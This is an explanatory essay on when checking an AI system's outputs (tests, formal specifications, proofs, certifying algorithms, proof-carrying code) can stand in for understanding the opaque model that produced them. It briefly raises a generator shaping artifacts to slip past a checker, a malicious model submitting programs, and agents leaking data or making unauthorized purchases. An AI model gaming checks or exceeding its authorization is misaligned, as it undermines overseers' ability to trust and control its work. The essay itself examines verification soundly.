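# Auditing What an AI System Produces Versus Understanding the Model That Produced It

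## Checking the output and understanding the model

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write computer programs, plans of action, mathematical proofs and precise software specifications, all of which people can inspect. Nobody can yet fully explain why a model wrote one program rather than another. Someone who wants to rely on a model's work can audit the work or try to understand the model, and it is not obvious when the audit is enough. Here, the *generator* is the model, the *artifact* is the inspectable thing it produces, and the *checker* is whatever accepts or rejects the artifact, which may be a set of tests, a person or another program.

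Suppose someone asks a model for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the model returns this, in the programming language Python:

```python
def sort_list(xs):
    if len(xs) <= 1:
        return xs
    pivot = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs[1:] if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in xs[1:] if x > pivot]
    return sort_list(smaller) + [pivot] + sort_list(larger)
```

The function takes the first number as a pivot, gathers the smaller numbers on one side and the larger ones on the other, and then repeats this on each side. Given 3, 1, 2, it returns 1, 2, 3. The person now has to decide whether to use the function, and might ask if it sorts correctly and why the model wrote it this way.

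An auditor can check whether the function sorts correctly without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. Given 2, 2, 1, the function returns 1, 2. It drops one of the 2s because, apart from the pivot, it keeps only numbers strictly smaller or strictly larger than the pivot. This doesn't explain why the model wrote the code that way. Perhaps the training data contained many versions with this shortcut, or the wording of the request made a list without repeats look like the right answer.

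If researchers instead traced the model's computation and found that it was reproducing quicksort, the textbook method this function resembles, they would learn something about the model and have some reason to hope the function is correct. But they still wouldn't know that this copy mishandles repeated numbers.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into short pieces called tokens, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. It would have generated the sorting function this way, a few characters at a time. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, using numbers called *weights*, of which a large model has billions.

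Developers set a model's weights by training rather than by hand. They start from random values and run a procedure, usually a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), that compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts each weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes deep learning in general as an automated search for a function that approximates whatever process generated the data.

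People who hold a model's weights can print out every number and replay every multiplication that led to the sorting function, but this gives them only a very long calculation, without an explanation. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training procedure, which is transparent, from the trained network, which is opaque. Students in a first machine learning course often write their own version of the training procedure, but in general nobody can work out, in terms that mean anything to a person, the rules by which the trained network turns inputs into outputs. Part of the difficulty may lie in what the network represents. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes up a suggestion by the philosophers Alvarado and Humphreys that a network's internal representations can have features that match no familiar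 concept, and that some of these may never be knowable.

The notion of *opacity* used here comes from Paul Humphreys. A system is opaque to a person at a given time when that person does not know all the elements of it that bear on whether to believe its results. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that opacity is therefore relative, so a system may be opaque to its users and less so to its engineers. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases where the person could not come to know those elements with their limited time, money and computing power. Because these limits are practical, better tools could in principle shrink the problem, which is the hope behind *interpretability*, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

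*Grounds for trust* (2019) restates opacity as the inability to access and survey all the steps of a justification. By that standard, the sorting function is not opaque but the model that generated it is, because a programmer can survey the function's seven lines in a minute or two and no one can survey the model's weights.

### Tests, specifications and proofs

A *test* runs a program on some input and compares the result with what ought to come out. Feeding 3, 1, 2 to the sorting function and expecting 1, 2, 3 is a unit test, a small test of one piece of code, and the flawed function passes it. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, an account of how a team at the AI company Anthropic checks code that its model Claude writes, warns that code can pass its unit tests and still leave the feature broken. Osmani prefers three other kinds:

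- An end-to-end test exercises the whole feature as a user would, for instance by opening a shop's website and confirming that the products appear cheapest first.
- A property test starts from a statement that must always hold and has a software library generate thousands of inputs to try to break it. "The output is as long as the input" would sink the function above almost immediately.
- A differential test runs the new program and an old, established one on the same inputs and looks for differences. Any standard sorting routine would serve.

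All of these cover only the inputs that a person or library ran. There are infinitely many lists, so a wrong function can still pass. Such a *false acceptance* is the basic risk of relying on a checker.

A *formal specification* is a statement of what the program must do, in a language precise enough for a machine to process. For sorting, two conditions suffice. If the input is $x$ and the output is $y$, with $n$ entries, then

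$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n,$$

and every value occurs in $y$ exactly as often as it occurs in $x$. It is easy to forget the condition about how often values occur. Without it the flawed function qualifies as a sorting function, and so does one that returns an empty list whatever the input.

Given a specification, someone can try to *prove* that the program satisfies it for every possible input. A person or a model writes the proof in a formal language, and software called a proof assistant checks each step mechanically. The best-known proof assistant at present is Lean. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, holds that proof gives a guarantee, whereas testing gives confidence. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he argues that the checking should rest on a kernel of a few thousand lines that people can audit completely, so that no one has to trust anything else,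 including the AI.

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that writing proofs suits language models, because if a model produces nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an arrangement in which a person writes the specification, the AI writes both the program and the proof, and the person runs a small proof checker. A *sound* checker never accepts an artifact that violates the specification it is given. It would therefore reject anything the model submitted for the function above, because no valid proof exists that the function meets the full sorting specification.

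Most software has no such proof. Kleppmann's explanation is that proofs took PhD-level training and a great deal of labour, and even makers of medical devices and aircraft seldom used them. Kleppmann and de Moura both expect AI to sharply reduce the training and labour required.

### Three grounds for trusting an output

The blog post *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* describes a chain in which training produces a network and the network produces an output. A person can check the output directly. Otherwise, they have to trust the network, either because they have examined it or because they trust the training that produced it.

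Whether people can check an output depends on what the output is. A reader who can follow a mathematical proof may accept it without trusting the mathematician, but a weak chess player cannot tell from the board whether a strong player's suggested move is good, and so has to trust both the strong player's skill and their wish to help. Even where checking is possible, people often skip it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. The proof assistant Lean appeals to them partly because it checks proofs for them.

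*Examining the model* covers interpretability, attempts to prove mathematical facts about the network, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. The post's example is a model that gives medical advice and must never recommend homeopathy. Its developers can train it not to and test it with trick questions until they are fairly sure it never will. They cannot be very sure, because they can't try every question or tell from the weights how the model would answer.

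*Trusting the training process* is the most indirect of the three. It requires knowing enough about how data and rewards shape a network to predict what the network will do on tasks nobody has examined. People trust one another this way, as when a patient relies on a surgeon's years of training, but the science of predicting behavior from training is much less settled for neural networks.

Checking the output and understanding the model can be combined as grounds for trust, but they differ in reach. Checking one artifact gives little evidence about the next. A well-supported fact about the model would apply to everything it produces, including outputs nobody checks, though usually with less certainty about any one of them. Kleppmann compares AI-written code that comes with a proof to the machine code that a compiler produces from source code, which programmers don't bother to read. The comparison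 fits the habit of leaving code unread, but the reasons for trust differ. Programmers leave machine code unread because they trust the compiler, which people designed and can study. With a language model, that trust would have to come from the proof.

The post also proposes having the model write a readable program that then does the work instead of the model.

### Code, plans and specifications

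Models produce many things that people can inspect. Three of them raise rather different problems.

Developers run tests on code, colleagues or other models review it, and occasionally someone proves it correct. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) proposes that a successful check should support only the claim that the artifact $A$ passes a named, repeatable procedure $V$ for a given specification $S$, written $V(A, S) = \mathrm{PASS}$, and not that $A$ is correct in an absolute sense.

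A plan is a sequence of steps that a model proposes before anyone acts. A plan for moving a company's files to a new server might be to copy the files, compare the copies with the originals, and then delete the originals. Often a person reads the plan and approves it. If someone has described the situation formally, a program called a plan validator can simulate the steps in order to confirm that each one is possible and that the last one reaches the goal. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) calls for a strict version of this check for AI agents, in which no action goes ahead until software has formally verified that it is safe. It cites cases in which agents leaked data or made purchases without authorization. All such checks depend on the formal description being accurate and complete. For example, if nobody recorded that the accounts department still uses the old server, the plan to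 delete the originals would pass.

The artifact can itself be a formal specification. A person types "sort this list" and the model writes the two conditions given earlier, or only one of them. A proof assistant can establish *conformance*, which is whether the function satisfies the written conditions. It cannot establish *fidelity*, which is whether those conditions match what the person meant. To check fidelity, people read the specification and try odd cases against it, such as whether an empty answer would pass. Kleppmann expects the hard part of verification to move to this step, and regards the risk of losing subtleties in translation as manageable.

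### The volume of AI-written code

Until recently, a careful team could avoid much of this problem by having people read everything the system produced. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 75% of professional developers read every line of AI-generated code, although those working on unfamiliar tasks tended to watch what the program did instead.

That habit is hard to keep up at the leading laboratories. AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which also warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace. Wang and two colleagues report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) that the number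 of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main shared repository rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. At the September rate, spending five minutes reading each change would take 2,500 hours a day, the full working time of over 300 people.

Wang's own team, which keeps its code in a separate repository, has moved most of the reading to machines and reserves human approval for riskier changes. Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but reversals reflect only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Confidence is lower elsewhere. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that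 they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

An AI system's output could become as poorly understood as the model that produced it. Code is readable in a way that weights are not, but this helps only if somebody reads it or a trustworthy checker checks it instead. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) covers the Claude Code team's statement that no one keeps a complete mental model of its codebase.

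Whether people can rely on an artifact without understanding its generator then depends on the answers to several questions:

- Does a checker exist for this kind of artifact, and is checking really easier than producing the thing?
- Does the check cover every case, or only the cases somebody tried?
- What else has to be right, from the compiler to the checker itself, for a pass to mean what it seems to mean?
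- Does the specification match what the person wanted?
- Could the generator have shaped the artifact to get past this particular checker, and if it had, would examining the model reveal it?
- What should people do when the output is a single action that they must take or refuse now, like the chess move, with nothing to check it against?

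## Why the origin of a result need not matter

The sorting function that drops repeated numbers would be just as wrong if a person had written it. Hans Reichenbach, in 1938, and later Karl Popper drew the standard distinction in the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, which covers how people arrive at an idea, and the *context of justification*, which covers the reasons for believing it. If a mathematician gets the idea for a theorem from a dream, the dream is neither a reason to reject the theorem nor a proof of it.

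The philosopher Eamon Duede applies the distinction to opaque AI in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. A trained network is opaque in Humphreys' sense.
2. Anyone who puts a claim forward as knowledge owes reasons that others can evaluate. If the only reason is that a network produced the claim, opacity blocks the evaluation.
3. People can also treat an output as a hint about where to look. A hint needs much less support than a finding, and good performance on examples held back from training is enough to make it worth following.
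4. If people then establish the claim by means that don't rely on the network, such as a proof, their reasons for believing it include nothing about the network.

Opacity therefore matters when the output is the claim, but not when somebody has independent grounds for the claim. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which requires that independent grounds exist and that somebody obtains them. Step 2 is more open to dispute than it looks, because it assumes that a strong record of correct answers is not by itself a good enough reason to accept a claim.

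### A theorem about knots

Duede's main example comes from pure mathematics. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and mathematicians describe knots by *invariants*, quantities that are the same for equivalent knots. The space around a hyperbolic knot, the kind at issue here, has a natural geometry, and its volume and other measurements are geometric invariants. Other invariants, such as a whole number called the *signature*, come from algebra. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered connection between the geometric and algebraic invariants.

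Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, describes how the team computed about twelve geometric invariants and the signature for 2.7 million knots, then trained a small network to predict the signature from the geometry. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so there was probably some relationship to find. The team then measured how sharply the network's output responded to small changes in each input, a technique called gradient saliency. The output was most sensitive to three inputs, and a second network trained on only those three was nearly as accurate.

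The three numbers describe the shape of a doughnut-like surface around the knot. One is a length $\lambda$, and the other two are the parts of a complex number $\mu$. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

$$\mathrm{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu),$$

where $K$ is the knot and $\mathrm{Re}$ takes the real part. When they plotted it, the signature $\sigma(K)$ was roughly half the slope. Their first conjecture was that, for some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ and every hyperbolic knot,

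$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K) + c_2,$$

where $\mathrm{vol}(K)$ is the volume. Several large datasets supported this, and it is false. The mathematicians found counterexamples among knots built from a special family of braids, and corrected the statement to

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{inj}(K)^3}.$$

Here $\mathrm{inj}(K)$, the injectivity radius, measures roughly how narrow the space around the knot gets. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) proved the corrected version in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*. They showed how to build a surface with any hyperbolic knot as its edge, and used the volume and injectivity radius to bound how complicated that surface can be. They then used an older theorem to get the signature from the surface.

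The network does not appear in the proof, so a mathematician who completely distrusted the network would have the same reasons to believe the theorem. The kind of evidence the network provided could not have replaced the proof, because large datasets had also supported the false conjecture.

One objection is that saliency is a way of looking inside the model, so the researchers did rely on some understanding of it. Duede replies that they applied it only to the inputs, whose meaning everybody knew, and that they could have found the same three inputs by trying combinations. Twelve inputs give only 220 sets of three. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have been enough, since the slope alone also predicts the signature 78% of the time. If so, the AI contributed less to the discovery, but Duede's point about justification gets stronger, because the theorem holds regardless of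 which tool provided the hint.

### Evidence short of proof

Duede's second case is about predicting where aftershocks occur. The best existing theory scored 0.583, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on past earthquakes scored 0.85, and its forecasts bore little relation to the theory's. The researchers then searched known physical quantities for ones that matched the network's forecasts. Three of them, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in those forecasts, though none was among the network's inputs or outputs. Duede holds that the reworked theory stands on its own merits, since it fits physical first principles, helps explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory.

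This case is weaker than the knots because there is no proof, and the researchers chose the three quantities because they agreed with an opaque network. If the earthquake records contained some distortion, the network could have learned it, and the theory could have ended up with the same distortion. Testing the theory on earthquakes not used to train the network would make the justification more independent, but in an empirical science independence is a matter of degree.

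### When the output is itself the finding

People often act on the output without confirming it any other way. Duede's example is protein folding, where networks such as AlphaFold predict a protein's three-dimensional shape. Yet *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) lists protein folding among the cases where an independent check can follow. Both descriptions can be right, because a laboratory can determine the structure by experiment, but the network's opacity matters to a biologist who skips that step. Similarly, when a network marks a fracture on an X-ray, the mark is only a hint if a radiologist then looks at the image, but the network's opacity matters if people treat the mark as a finding without that check.

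Scorzato describes two situations where checking a system's outputs isn't enough. In safety-critical systems that run in real time, there may be no practical way to check. In others, such as legal compliance, people need to know how much the system missed. A bank can investigate every payment that a network flags and still learn nothing about the illegal payments the network missed. Users then have to depend on the reliability of the network itself, and Scorzato argues that statistics alone cannot establish this. Any estimate of error rests on assumptions about the model, and people can't judge those assumptions well when the model is too complex to interpret. As evidence, Scorzato points to adversarial examples, which are images that a network gets wrong, often with more than 99% reported confidence, although they look the same to a person as images it classifies correctly.

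What would people need to know about the system in such cases? Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency into three kinds and argues that having one does not guarantee having another:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the system carries out. Climate models can lose it as programmers add local fixes that have no theoretical motive.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists found errors in the standard software for their field only when they compared the results of two packages.
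- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on particular hardware. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment of balloon-borne telescopes, and no amount of reading the code would reveal it.

Someone who replays every multiplication in a language model has something close to run transparency but still doesn't know which algorithm the model follows. Creel wants transparency partly because it helps people detect results caused by a fault in the system, since they often can't verify a result without a computer. This fits Duede's argument, because the need for transparency is greatest where step 4 fails.

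### Trust without transparency

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for trust* that justification doesn't require following a computation's steps. Their position, *computational reliabilism*, adapts Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky one from an unreliable machine, makes a good cup tomorrow more likely. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. Likewise, a person who believes $p$ because of a reliable computation $m$ is justified in believing $p$.

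Durán and Formanek wrote about computer simulations, and they name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation ask whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis asks whether differently built models agree.
- The history of the method includes its failures as well as its successes.
- Expert knowledge also counts, though they consider it weak by itself.

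Each source needs to be reliable in turn, and they admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning but does not reduce it to trusting a system's track record. The chapter treats reliability as a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. Its warning example is a 2016 network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with roughly 95% accuracy. Durán argues that this accuracy is no reason to believe that a person is a criminal because of their face. Tracing which facial measurements drove the verdict would not help either, since this only describes how the network reached it. Durán asks instead whether the whole practice meets scientific standards, from the choice of data to how the relevant communities judge the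 method.

Computational reliabilism is probably the best available account of why a doctor may reasonably act on a well-tested diagnostic system. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies it to fracture detection and sepsis prediction, and describes the resulting reasons as defeasible, meaning that new evidence can overturn them. Language models are a harder case. A weather simulation can be verified against the equations that people wrote down for it, but a general-purpose language model has no such equations. Its users also keep giving it new kinds of task, so the evidence for its reliability is mostly its history on similar tasks.

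### Whether machine-written code needs a different justification

When a language model writes a program, people can examine the program as well as the model's track record. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Kevin Davey discuss a 2023 project in which a model wrote short programs for building *cap sets*, which are sets of points where no three distinct points add up to zero in a particular arithmetic. An evaluation program scored each attempt, and the model used earlier programs as material for new ones. One program built a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Mathematicians could confirm the result by checking only the points.

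By contrast, Chacón Sartori (2025) argues in *Architectures of Error* that people cannot assess AI-written code with the same assumptions or methods as human-written code, because its errors have different causes. Programmers get tired or misunderstand the task, but they can notice a slip and revise their thinking. A model reproduces statistical patterns, so it can write code that looks plausible line by line but is incoherent as a whole, call functions that don't exist, repeat insecure coding patterns from its training data, or give a different program when asked again. Chacón Sartori therefore considers ordinary unit tests insufficient and recommends testing the code's meaning more rigorously, running tests repeatedly, and keeping records of the prompts and model versions.

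This is good advice about which tests to run, and it is compatible with Duede's argument. The standard for a correct sorting function is the same whoever wrote it, but the origin affects how likely it is that a fault has slipped past an imperfect check. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct function and one in ten wrong ones. If 1% of a generator's functions are wrong, about one accepted function in a thousand will be wrong. If half are wrong, it will be about one in eleven. A sound checker with a complete specification would reject every wrong function, so the origin would not matter. Most software checks fall well short of that, so Chacón Sartori's concern applies to most AI-written code today.

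Programs also differ from theorems in how they are used. Mathematicians could throw the knot network away once they had their conjecture, but people keep a generated program and run it. Anything the specification leaves open, such as how much memory the program uses, still depends on how the generator wrote it.

### A proof nobody can read

Step 4 is simplest when people can read the independent justification. The classic case where they cannot is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), Alfred Kempe announced a proof in 1879 that was short enough for people to read, but Percy John Heawood found a mistake in it 11 years later. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem using a list of 1,482 arrangements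 of regions. Every map must contain at least one of them, and none can occur in a smallest map that needs a fifth colour. Computers at the University of Illinois checked the arrangements because there was far too much work to do by hand.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians knew the four-color theorem empirically, as scientists know the result of an experiment. No person could survey the whole proof, so belief in the theorem seemed to need an extra premise, that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. That is a claim about equipment, which people can only establish by experience. Others worried about the hardware, for instance that an electrical surge might have spoiled the check of a single arrangement. In Creel's terms, this is a worry about run transparency.

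Duede and Davey side with the philosopher Tyler Burge, whose reply compares the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may recall having proved a lemma that morning. They do not test their memory first, and the finished paper contains no premise about how well it works. People may rely on memory in reasoning unless they have grounds to doubt it. Burge holds that the same goes for Appel and Haken's program, because it did what they would have done by hand, only faster, and they understood exactly what it was doing at each point. On his view, evidence of a malfunction would remove their justification, but they did not need to prove beforehand that there was none. The reply seems right, and Kempe's case also supports it, since readers can survey a proof and still miss the error.

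Burge's reply depends on the program being transparent, so it doesn't apply to neural networks. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has never misjudged whether a graph is four-colourable and that now approves every case on Appel and Haken's list. This would be strong inductive evidence, like the word of a genius with a perfect record who can't explain anything, but they would not call it mathematical knowledge. If an opaque model instead writes out a full formal proof, and a proof checker whose workings people understand accepts it, the justification comes from the checker, even if no person could read the proof or say how the model found it. If the model states a theorem without producing the proof, people can rely only on its record.

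Mathematicians have largely accepted computer proofs of this kind. In 1997 they immediately accepted a simpler version with 633 arrangements. The newest version, which six researchers posted in March 2026, uses 8,202 arrangements and yields a faster method of colouring maps. One of the six, Carsten Thomassen, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof without a computer. He wants a simpler explanation of why four colours suffice, which no checker supplies. Following the mathematician William Thurston, *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) places such understanding at the centre of the discipline, but someone who only wants to colour a map does not need it.

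## Why checking can be easier than producing

Once a sound checker has accepted a formal proof, it doesn't matter who or what wrote it, and the argument for this is very short. As before, write $V(A, S) = \mathrm{PASS}$ when a checker $V$ accepts an artifact $A$ for a specification $S$. The checker is sound for $S$ if

$$\text{for every artifact } A:\quad V(A,S)=\mathrm{PASS} \;\Rightarrow\; A \text{ satisfies } S.$$

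Suppose the checker accepts a program. Soundness means that every artifact the checker accepts satisfies $S$, so this program does too. This holds whether the program came from a careful engineer, a random number generator or a malicious model.

If the checker is sound, a bad generator may never produce anything that passes, but it cannot get a false statement accepted, no matter how many times it tries. An imperfect test suite lacks this guarantee and will eventually pass a wrong function if a generator keeps submitting them.

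The difficulty is in getting a suitable checker. Somebody has to show that it is sound, meaning that it accepts only correct artifacts. Soundness alone isn't enough, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. A useful checker also has to accept a good share of the correct artifacts (one that accepts all of them is *complete*), and using it has to be easier than doing the work again.

### A certificate for a greatest common divisor

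Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two given numbers by dividing repeatedly and keeping the remainder each time. For 252 and 198 it goes:

$$252 = 1\times198+54,\quad 198=3\times54+36,\quad 54=1\times36+18,\quad 36=2\times18.$$

The last remainder before zero is 18, so the answer is 18. Someone who sees only the answer can confirm that 18 divides both numbers, since $252 = 14\times18$ and $198=11\times18$. But this doesn't show that no larger number does. A slightly longer version of the algorithm also works backwards through the divisions and returns two multipliers, 4 and −5, with

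$$4\times252-5\times198=1008-990=18.$$

Now let $d$ be any number that divides both 252 and 198, so that $252=dm$ and $198=dn$ for whole numbers $m$ and $n$. Then $18=4\cdot 252-5\cdot 198=d(4m-5n)$, so $d$ divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. The multipliers 4 and 5 are a *certificate*, extra information that makes the answer easy to check. The check takes two divisions, two multiplications and a subtraction.

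A wrong answer has no valid certificate. If a faulty program returned 36, it would fail the check because 36 does not divide 198. If it returned 9, which divides both numbers, it would need multipliers that give 9, and none exist because $252x+198y$ is always a multiple of 18. If it returned 18 with the wrong multipliers, the checker would reject a correct answer, which is inconvenient but does not mislead anyone.

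### Programs that justify their answers

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a *certifying algorithm* as one that returns an output $y$ and a certificate $w$ for an input $x$. A simple checker accepts $x$, $y$ and $w$ only if $w$ proves that $y$ is correct for $x$.

The software library LEDA adopted this idea after a bug. In 1991 the library gained a program that decides whether a network of points and lines can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Its algorithm had been proved correct. In 1993 a researcher sent the developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a drawing without crossings of a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw that way. They took some days to find the programming mistake, and then decided that programs should justify their answers in a way that users can easily check.

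When a network can be drawn without crossings, the new program returns a layout. When it can't, the program identifies one of two forbidden patterns inside the network: five points all joined to one another, or two groups of three points with every point in one group joined to every point in the other. The lines in the pattern may pass through extra points. A short counting argument shows that neither pattern can be drawn without crossings, so the user can be sure that the whole network can't be either.

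In the early twentieth century, Kazimierz Kuratowski proved the much harder theorem that every impossible network contains one of the patterns. His theorem explains why the program can always find a certificate, but the user doesn't need to know it, because the easy argument explains why a certificate is convincing. Often, the producer needs hard mathematics for completeness, while the user needs only soundness.

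McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory algorithms course. For many other problems, nobody has found a good certificate yet.

### Which claims have short certificates

Computer scientists have a general theory of this. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class *NP* if there is a fast checker $V$ and a polynomial $p$ such that, for every input $x$,

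$$\text{the answer is yes} \iff \text{some } w \text{ with } |w|\le p(|x|) \text{ makes } V(x,w) \text{ accept}.$$

Here $|x|$ is the length of $x$, and "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $|x|$.

One such problem is deciding whether a given map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring regions differ. A valid colouring is the certificate. A map with 100 regions has about $5\times10^{47}$ possible colourings, but the checker has to compare at most 294 pairs of neighbours. Nobody knows a method that quickly finds a valid colouring for every map that has one, and most researchers expect that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

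The definition requires a short certificate only when the answer is yes. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that exists for every map that can't be coloured with three colours. This matters less for work that people give to a model, because someone who wants a sorting function needs one correct function with its proof, and rarely needs a proof that no such function exists.

It is harder to check a claim that a chess move wins by force. The player must have a good answer to every reply, then to every reply after that, and so on to the end of the game, and a complete certificate has to cover all the replies. If the opponent has 30 legal moves each time, ten replies already give about 590 trillion lines of play. A forced checkmate in two moves is short enough to write out, but most good moves don't force mate that quickly. For chess on boards of any size, theorists have proved that deciding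 who wins takes exponential time in the worst case, and they don't expect short certificates to exist.

*Interactive proofs* go further by letting the checker ask questions. Suppose a prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two, shuffles the names of its points and asks the prover which network it was. A sufficiently powerful prover can always answer correctly if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same, because the shuffled copy could then have come from either. The probability that a false claim passes 20 rounds is $1/2^{20}$, less than one in a million. As in the earlier soundness argument, the checker assumes nothing about the prover, except that it cannot see the checker's random choices, but there is now a small chance of error.

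In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can be used to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That includes chess on boards of any size, provided the rules keep games reasonably short. But the prover has to do a calculation about as hard as solving the game. A chess program that plays well without solving the game can't do that, because it hasn't proved that its move is best. Interactive proofs therefore make more claims checkable in principle, but they don't help much when a model's advice rests on good judgement.

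### Rice's theorem and proof-carrying code

*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, is a well-known reason to doubt that checking software can work at all. The theorem is that for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can always tell whether a program sorts correctly. Given any program $P$, someone can write a new program that first runs $P$ and then sorts its own input. The new program sorts correctly exactly when $P$ eventually stops. An algorithm that could always recognise correct sorting programs could therefore tell whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

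The theorem rules out a procedure that, given only a program, always determines whether it is correct. A checker does not have to do this, because it can reject programs whose correctness it cannot establish and can require the producer to supply a proof. Finding a proof may be arbitrarily hard, but verifying that each step of a written proof follows the rules is mechanical.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, built a system on this idea and called it *proof-carrying code*. Their example was the packet filter, a tiny program that looks at each piece of data arriving from a network and decides whether some application wants it. For speed, a filter runs inside the core of the operating system, where a faulty program can corrupt the whole machine. Call that core the host. The procedure has five steps:

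1. The host's designers publish a safety policy. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards in its own code, which guarantees that it finishes. It must also leave certain parts of the processor alone.
2. The policy includes a mechanical procedure that turns a filter's machine code into a logical statement, the *safety predicate*. If the predicate is true, the filter obeys the policy.
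3. The producer writes a filter, computes its safety predicate, finds a proof of it, and sends the code and the proof together.
4. The host computes the safety predicate again from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement.
5. If the proof is valid, the host runs the filter at full speed with no further checks.

The individual conditions can be simple. For example, one filter loads eight bytes starting at position 8 of the packet. The policy allows a filter to read at any position that is a multiple of 8 and lies inside the packet, and to assume that the packet has at least 64 bytes. Since 8 is a multiple of 8 and less than 64, the filter may read there.

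The fourth step deals with tampering. If an attacker changes the code, its safety predicate will almost certainly change, and the old proof will no longer match it. If the attacker changes both the code and the proof and the check still succeeds, the new filter is also safe for the host to run.

Necula and Lee tested four packet filters. When their theorem prover needed no human help, it took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, while the host took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds to check one, thousands of times less. The checker was about five pages of C code. The filters ran about ten times faster than standard filters, which the operating system supervises while they run. For one of the four, the time saved made up for the checking time after about 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on the network they measured.

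The work had moved to the producer. Necula and Lee's prover sometimes got stuck until a person added a new fact about arithmetic, and they named automatic proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. Kleppmann and de Moura expect AI to reduce this labour sharply. The guarantee still covers only what the policy specifies, so a filter that passes might select the wrong packets.

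### Small kernels that anyone can search with

Proof assistants apply the same division to mathematics in general, using a design that dates to Robin Milner's work in the 1970s. Gordon recounts in *From LCF to HOL* that Milner's first proof checker, LCF, ran short of memory because it stored every proof in full. Its successor, Edinburgh LCF, performed the steps of a proof but kept only the resulting theorem. Milner then needed a way to stop anyone from creating a "theorem" without proving it.

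Milner solved this by making theorems a protected kind of data. A small part of the program, now usually called the *kernel*, contains the axioms and one function for each rule of inference. One such function might take the theorems "$P$" and "if $P$ then $Q$" and return the theorem "$Q$", failing if its inputs don't match that pattern. No other code can create a theorem. Users can write search programs of any complexity, called *tactics*, but a tactic with a bug simply fails to produce the theorem.

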